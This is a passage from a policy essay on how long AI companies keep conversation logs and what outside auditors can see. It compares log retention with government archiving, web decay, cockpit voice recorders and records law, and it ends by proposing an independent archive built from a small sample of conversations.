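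An invented case shows how much evidence such a sample could preserve. A software update on 1 February causes a chatbot to discourage some users from seeking medical help, and another update on 1 May happens to fix it. Nobody asks about the fault until September, when a 30-day log contains nothing from those three months. The weekly checks did not cover this fault. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and the company kept 1% of them, an auditor has 89,000 from the period. A fault in 0.2% of conversations would appear in about 178 of these, enough for the auditor to estimate its rate to within 0.03 percentage points and see that the fault began in February.

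Short retention therefore does little harm to an audit of known faults in today's system, but it can make an audit of last spring's system impossible. The harm comes mainly from deleting all conversations early rather than most of them, since an auditor could answer most questions from a small random sample.

### What the new outside auditors will be able to see

Two new arrangements in the United States will bring more outside auditors into AI companies, but neither seems to guarantee that old logs will still exist when the auditors arrive.

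Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to four layers of control, including an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the company's controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the government announced no means of enforcing the accord. Neither article mentions a right to see activity logs or a period for keeping them.

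The companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, logs kept for 30 days will go back only to 1 December, and the records from about two thirds of the period since the companies signed will already be missing.

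Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. She adds that an evaluator needs access to enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

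For now, access depends on what each company negotiates. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a company's reasoning follows from its evidence but can't check the evidence against transcripts.

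Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access in October, which it called "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This should let METR see far more than a finished report. But Anthropic's own employees cannot by default read the text it stores from customers of its strongest models, and some customers keep their conversations in their own accounts. An evaluator with the same permissions as an employee could therefore still find a large part of the record inaccessible or gone.

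On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and it presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

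From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes.

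The Act does not name activity logs among those materials. The audit covers whether the developer has met related duties and followed its published safety framework, which concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths. A developer might argue that an auditor can check this from policies, test results and interviews. The auditor could reply that the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and that an auditor has to examine some ordinary transcripts to tell whether the company is missing any. An audit of biased recruitment software or wrongly cancelled flights would fall outside the Act.

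The audit provisions also set no retention period for logs, so an auditor who visits once a year and finds only 30 days of logs can examine about 8% of the year. Four visits would raise that to about a third. An auditor appointed early could cover more of the year by asking the developer to keep a random sample of logs from January onwards, although the Act does not expressly require the developer to agree.

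The auditor may not be able to keep evidence either. To protect secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping materials, and require the auditor to review everything on its premises. If the developer then deletes the transcripts on schedule, no later auditor can check whether the first one read them correctly.

The auditor's report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, so it should at least show whether anyone looked at transcripts. The developer publishes the report with redactions and keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

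## How keeping AI logs differs from archiving other media

Auditors would like companies to keep a small sample of transcripts for years, while users have good reasons to want most transcripts deleted. Archivists have long faced a similar choice with paper, and they keep very little. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) permanently keeps only 1% to 3% of the documents the federal government creates, according to its *About the National Archives*.

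### How archivists choose

*Appraisal* is an archivist's decision about which records to keep permanently. Archivists usually decide about a whole category, such as an agency's expense claims, instead of reading each document, and write the decision into a *records schedule*. The agency eventually transfers permanent records to the archive and destroys temporary ones after a set time.

Under NARA's *Appraisal Policy of the National Archives* (2007), staff consider whether the information in a record exists anywhere else, whether people will be able to find and read it, whether it documents a decision that set a precedent, and whether it helps a researcher understand other permanent records. They consider volume and cost only in doubtful cases. NARA considers future research value the hardest factor to judge, because records that few people use today may become important later.

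An archivist who applied these questions to the travel agency's chatbot would probably permanently keep a list of which model version and system prompt ran on which dates. The list takes up little space, exists nowhere else and helps explain every transcript. Millions of conversations about baggage allowances would be temporary records. A complaint that led the agency to change its cancellation rules might be a permanent one, because it set a precedent.

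The public can see which records the government plans to destroy. Agencies propose schedules, and NARA's *Federal Records Management* describes a public comment process for temporary records. NARA then publishes the approved schedules online. It is unlawful to destroy federal records without a schedule or against its instructions, according to NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal*. A historian who finds a gap can therefore look up whether a rule allowed the agency to destroy the records. AI companies also publish retention periods, but they generally set them without consulting an outside archivist or the public.

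According to the UK National Archives, government departments traditionally review paper records twice. They first review them after about five years and destroy those with no value. They review the rest when the records are nearly 20 years old and it is easier to judge what mattered. Departments can select digital records for preservation earlier, before the formats and systems become obsolete. A company that deletes its AI logs after 30 days keeps them for about one-sixtieth of the time that departments keep paper records before the first review.

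Archivists also document *provenance*, meaning who created, kept and used a record before it reached the archive. The significance of archival material depends heavily on the context of its creation, according to a former glossary of the Society of American Archivists. For the same reason, archivists do not mix records from different sources, a rule that Case Western Reserve University includes in its definition of provenance.

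An AI company can follow this rule without identifying its users. It can remove a patient's name from a transcript and still record the date, model version, system prompt and product. If it mixes anonymous chats from several products without these labels, an auditor can't tell which system made which mistake.

Archives often protect people by closing a record to the public instead of destroying it. In Britain, many files with personal information stay closed for 84 years. The National Archives bases this on a lifespan of 100 years and the assumption that an adult of unknown age was at least 16. Files about children may stay closed for 100 years, but the public can see some less sensitive personal data as soon as departments transfer it.

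A transcript from 2026 closed on these terms would open in 2110. Until then, somebody would have to guard it and pay to store it. Archives can also close records that were already open to the public. PoliticsHome reports that staff at the National Archives did this to 45 records in 2019 and 470 in 2023.

### Media that nobody meant to keep

Librarians use the term *printed ephemera* for tickets, posters, leaflets and other items that people normally throw away after use. Many survive because printers made a lot of copies and somebody happened to keep one. John Johnson, printer to the University of Oxford, collected such items in the early twentieth century, and the university's Bodleian Library now has his collection.

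Copies outside the institution also saved some early television. In the 1960s and 1970s the BBC wiped many videotapes to reuse them, and dozens of early episodes of *Doctor Who* are still missing. Others survive because the BBC had sold film copies to foreign broadcasters. Nine episodes turned up in Nigeria in 2013. Viewers recorded the sound at home, so the missing episodes survive without pictures, much as a screenshot of a chat can survive without the tool results.

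Researchers have measured both how many web pages disappear and how far outside copies make up for the losses. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) examined about a million addresses from Common Crawl, a service that regularly saves copies of web pages, with roughly equal numbers from each year between 2013 and 2023. In October 2023, 25% of the pages were no longer accessible, including 38% of those from 2013. The researchers counted a page as lost only if there was a clear sign that it or its server no longer worked.

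*Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of how much has disappeared altogether. Internet Archive staff checked a larger set of 5.4 million addresses from the same research against the Wayback Machine, the archive's collection of saved pages. About 26% of the pages were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of most of these (16% of all the pages), leaving about 10% with no copy there.

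The real loss could be higher, because the sample left out pages that disappeared before Common Crawl found them. It also counted rewritten pages as live, so the airline's cancellation page would count as live even if its old rules were gone. The loss could also be lower, because smaller web archives may have some of the missing 10%.

In a separate test, the Internet Archive collected 88,000 links from *New York Times* pages published in 2013 and found that only about 2% had vanished completely. But it took the links from pages it had already saved, so it was more likely to have saved the linked pages too. An auditor who works only from surviving transcripts has the same sampling bias.

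Web archives can capture few chatbot conversations, because most are behind login walls, which the Internet Archive names as one of the obstacles to its work. If the user, the deployer and the provider all delete their copies, there is usually no other copy to find, as there was at the Nigerian television station.

Social media posts disappear much faster than web pages. Chapekis and colleagues collected 3,000 newly posted public tweets every half hour in the spring of 2023 and checked daily whether they were still visible. By mid-June, 18% of the 4.8 million tweets were no longer visible. Half of those had disappeared within six days.

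The missing tweets differed from those that remained. More than half of the tweets from accounts with the default profile picture had disappeared, often because the whole account was gone. Someone who had started collecting in June would have missed many of these accounts without knowing it. The researchers could measure the loss only because they had sampled the tweets as they were posted. The best time to sample AI conversations is likewise when they take place.

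Unlike these tweets, some posts, such as Instagram stories, are designed to disappear from public view after 24 hours. An archivist has to save such a post while it is visible or ask its creator for a copy. A temporary chat with an AI system is harder to save because it is never public.

### What carries over to AI logs

The table compares AI logs with two kinds of material that archives already collect.

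| | Government files | Public web pages | AI logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Large, but agencies sort files into categories | Hundreds of billions of pages | Tens of billions of conversations at OpenAI alone |
| People in the record | Officials and those who deal with them | Mostly people and organisations that chose to publish | Users who expected privacy, and people they mention |
| Outside copies | Sometimes, with recipients or other agencies | Often, in web archives | Rarely, unless the user or deployer kept one |
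| Meaning without the original system | Usually clear | Usually clear, though some features stop working | The words are clear, but often not their cause |
| Default | Keep until a schedule allows destruction | Keep until the owner removes the page | Delete after a set period |
| Who selects, and when | Agencies and archivists, often years later | Web archives, while the page is online | The company, usually in advance |
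| Who may read it | The public, after any closure period | Anyone | The user, some company staff and sometimes a court |

The volume of AI logs is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a company could choose what to keep without reading every conversation. Reading the 20 million conversations in the New York copyright case at one a minute would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 167 years. Archivists don't select government files one by one either, and NARA tells its staff to avoid sampling methods that require a decision about each item. An AI company could similarly set rules for categories, such as keeping every system prompt but only a small sample of conversations, and could publish those rules and record what it destroyed under them.

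Waiting years before selecting which records to keep is harder with AI logs than with government files. A government department can lock a file away for 20 years and then decide whether it matters. A chatbot company that did the same would have to store every user's private conversations for 20 years to choose the few worth keeping.

The two kinds of record also expose different people. A policy file mainly documents the work of officials, who owe the public an explanation of it. A chat log documents what a company's system did, but most of the private information in it belongs to the user. Keeping the log to hold the company to account therefore puts the user's privacy at risk.

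### Recorders that overwrite themselves

An AI log is more like an airliner's cockpit voice recorder than a government file. The recorder runs continuously, captures people who might prefer not to be recorded, and routinely erases its oldest audio, so a two-hour recorder holds only the last two hours of sound.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills the opening for an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as the plane climbed from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. Under the airline's manual, they should have stopped the voice recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, but they didn't. By the time maintenance staff came to pull the breaker, the recorder had overwritten the audio from the flight.

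The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still found the cause. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The undamaged bolt holes were part of the evidence.

Without the recording, however, investigators couldn't tell whether anything besides the noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone. The remedy might have been new equipment, a different procedure or better training, depending on the answer.

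A record that nobody made left a bigger gap. Boeing's rules required workers to document opening the plug at the factory, but they did not. The NTSB never found out who opened it, and a longer voice recording would not have helped.

Two-hour recorders are worst at preserving near misses. A crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and saves the sound. After a near miss, the plane keeps running, so the recorder does too and can overwrite the incident. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which a plane, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission or by mistake.

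A recording can also be lost before people realize they need it. In 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew low over waiting planes. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts that the recording was gone before the airline's officials learned how serious the event had been.

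For more than 20 years, authorities mainly relied on people to stop the recorder in time. The NTSB asked for mandatory procedures in 2002, and the FAA advised airlines to adopt them the next year, but recordings were still being lost. Under the new rule, most airliners built since May 2025 must have recorders that keep 25 hours. A 2024 act of Congress also requires airlines to refit existing planes by May 2030. Some smaller-capacity aircraft have more time. FAA (2026) reminded operators in August that the next deadline is 2 February 2027.

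Several conditions make this rule workable. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and the FAA estimates the total cost for new aircraft at $6.6 million a year. The law defines which events airlines must report. An independent investigator can collect the recorder, and the FAA may not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

Pilots' unions still objected, fearing that recordings would leak, that employers or prosecutors would use them, and that crews would talk less openly. The FAA decided that the safety benefit outweighed these concerns, but acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back.

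AI services share only some of these conditions. Text is cheap to store, and software can record it continuously. But laws such as California's SB 53 cover catastrophic incidents, not a wrong dose from a pharmacy chatbot, and few if any countries have an AI investigator with powers like the NTSB's. Chatbot logs also include people asking about their health or their marriage, whereas cockpit recordings capture a few professionals at work.

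AI logs can also expire while the system is idle. A 30-day log deletes its entries after 30 days even if nobody has used the system since the incident. A plane's voice recorder runs only when the plane has power, so it loses nothing while the plane stands in a hangar for a month.

Extending the recording time from two hours to 25 makes it 12.5 times as long. The same proportional increase would extend a 30-day AI log to 375 days. This would preserve records of far more incidents, but it would also expose about 12.5 times as many conversations to a thief.

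AI companies could apply another lesson from flight 1282 at much lower cost. After the accident, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as the crew, responsible for saving recordings, because pilots dealing with an emergency may forget. A chatbot company could go further and have its software copy a conversation's transcript to protected storage as soon as a user complains about the conversation.

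### When an AI output is an official record

Government bodies have less freedom than private companies to delete AI outputs, because some of those outputs may be official records. In a memo dated 21 August 2026, NARA explained how American agencies should decide which outputs are records, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

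Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends mainly on what officials do with it. They should consider, for example, whether the agency relied on it for a decision, shared it with others or saved it in an agency system. A chatbot conversation is probably not a record if an employee asks some early research questions and never uses the answers, but an AI summary of a meeting probably is one if she circulates it.

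Prompts can be records too. An agency may decide to keep the prompts its staff use to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. If a journalist later sues because the agency overlooked a document, the prompts could show whether the search was too narrow.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agency must keep an AI output. Suppose a benefits officer asks a commercial chatbot to summarise an applicant's medical file, reads the summary on the screen and rejects the claim. The officer relied on the summary, which is a reason to keep it, but NARA also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that stays on the platform of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the officer saves nothing and the provider deletes its copy after 30 days, the applicant may be unable to show that the summary left out her diagnosis.

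NARA's treatment of activity logs, which it calls audit trails, causes a similar difficulty. An audit trail does not become a federal record just because it exists in an AI system, but it does become one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. The strongest protection may therefore begin only after somebody suspects a problem, when the log may already be gone. NARA's memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so other laws may require the agency to preserve the log before then.

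Even an AI output that is a federal record may not last long. A *transitory* record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial duty, and the agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. An agency can destroy an *intermediary* record after using it to create the next record. An AI draft of a report could be an intermediary record, and a preliminary draft that nobody circulated might not be a record at all. California, by contrast, requires agencies to keep the first AI draft of a police report.

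If an AI output becomes an email or a final report, the agency keeps it for as long as any other email or report of that kind. But NARA does not count unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT or Gemini as a federal record. An archive could therefore still hold a report when no one can run the model that produced it.

Other public bodies have stricter rules. The University of Washington tells staff that prompts and answers are both university records, even when the prompt exists only on a vendor's server. Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* requires public authorities to document all their interactions with generative AI and to keep prompts and responses for the minimum retention period that applies. An investigator would find more under these rules, but officials would have to manage many trivial exchanges.

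The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to use risk to decide which outputs, prompts and sources they need to keep. It also warns that AI systems generally make poor recordkeeping systems, so saving a conversation inside the chatbot may not be enough.

### Could a company's chat logs count as an archive?

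The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data beyond the usual limit if it uses the data solely for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the work allows it. The organisation can also refuse a request for erasure if erasing the data would make the work impossible or seriously harm it.

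An ordinary AI company probably can't use the archiving part of this exception. The regulation's preamble describes archives as services with a legal obligation to acquire, preserve and provide access to records of lasting public value. Unlike a national archive, OpenAI and the pharmacy have no such obligation, even if their logs would interest future historians.

The research part is more promising because the preamble includes privately funded research. A company could argue that it keeps a coded random sample solely to study how often its chatbot makes mistakes. That argument would be much harder to defend if the company also used the sample for advertising. Health information needs a further legal basis, such as the patient's explicit consent.

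Neither part requires a company to keep anything. A company could offer a selection of its logs to a national archive, but the archive would have to decide whether its legal duties covered them.

### An archive of AI conversations

Researchers have already made some conversations available for long-term study. WildChat, for example, contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to publication in return for free access. Outsiders can study them without asking OpenAI. But, as with other donated chats, the volunteers may not behave like typical users, and nobody can take back copies that others have downloaded.

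A closed archive could avoid part of this problem. Suppose a service with 100 million conversations a day sends one in 100,000, chosen at random, to an independent archive. The archive also receives the model version, system prompt and tool results, but no names. Approved auditors can search the collection, and the public gets access after 84 years.

The archive would receive 365,000 conversations a year, about 1/8,000 of the number in the company's 30-day log. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would appear about 365 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 10%. A person who had 1,000 conversations that year would have a 1% chance of finding any of them in the archive.

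Even so, the plan has serious weaknesses. What users write can still identify them, and they often mention relatives and colleagues who never agreed to have their information kept. A breach would expose a small collection, but one covering many years. Letting users opt out would make the sample less representative, but many would reasonably object if they couldn't.

The archive would also need money and trustworthy managers for 84 years, longer than most technology companies have existed. AI companies might refuse to supply system prompts they consider trade secrets.

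The archive also could not promise that only auditors would read the conversations, because a court might order it to hand them over, as in the New York copyright case. Lawmakers could protect the archive from such orders, but a complete ban would also stop the patient who received the wrong dose from using her own transcript in court if the archive had it, which is unlikely.
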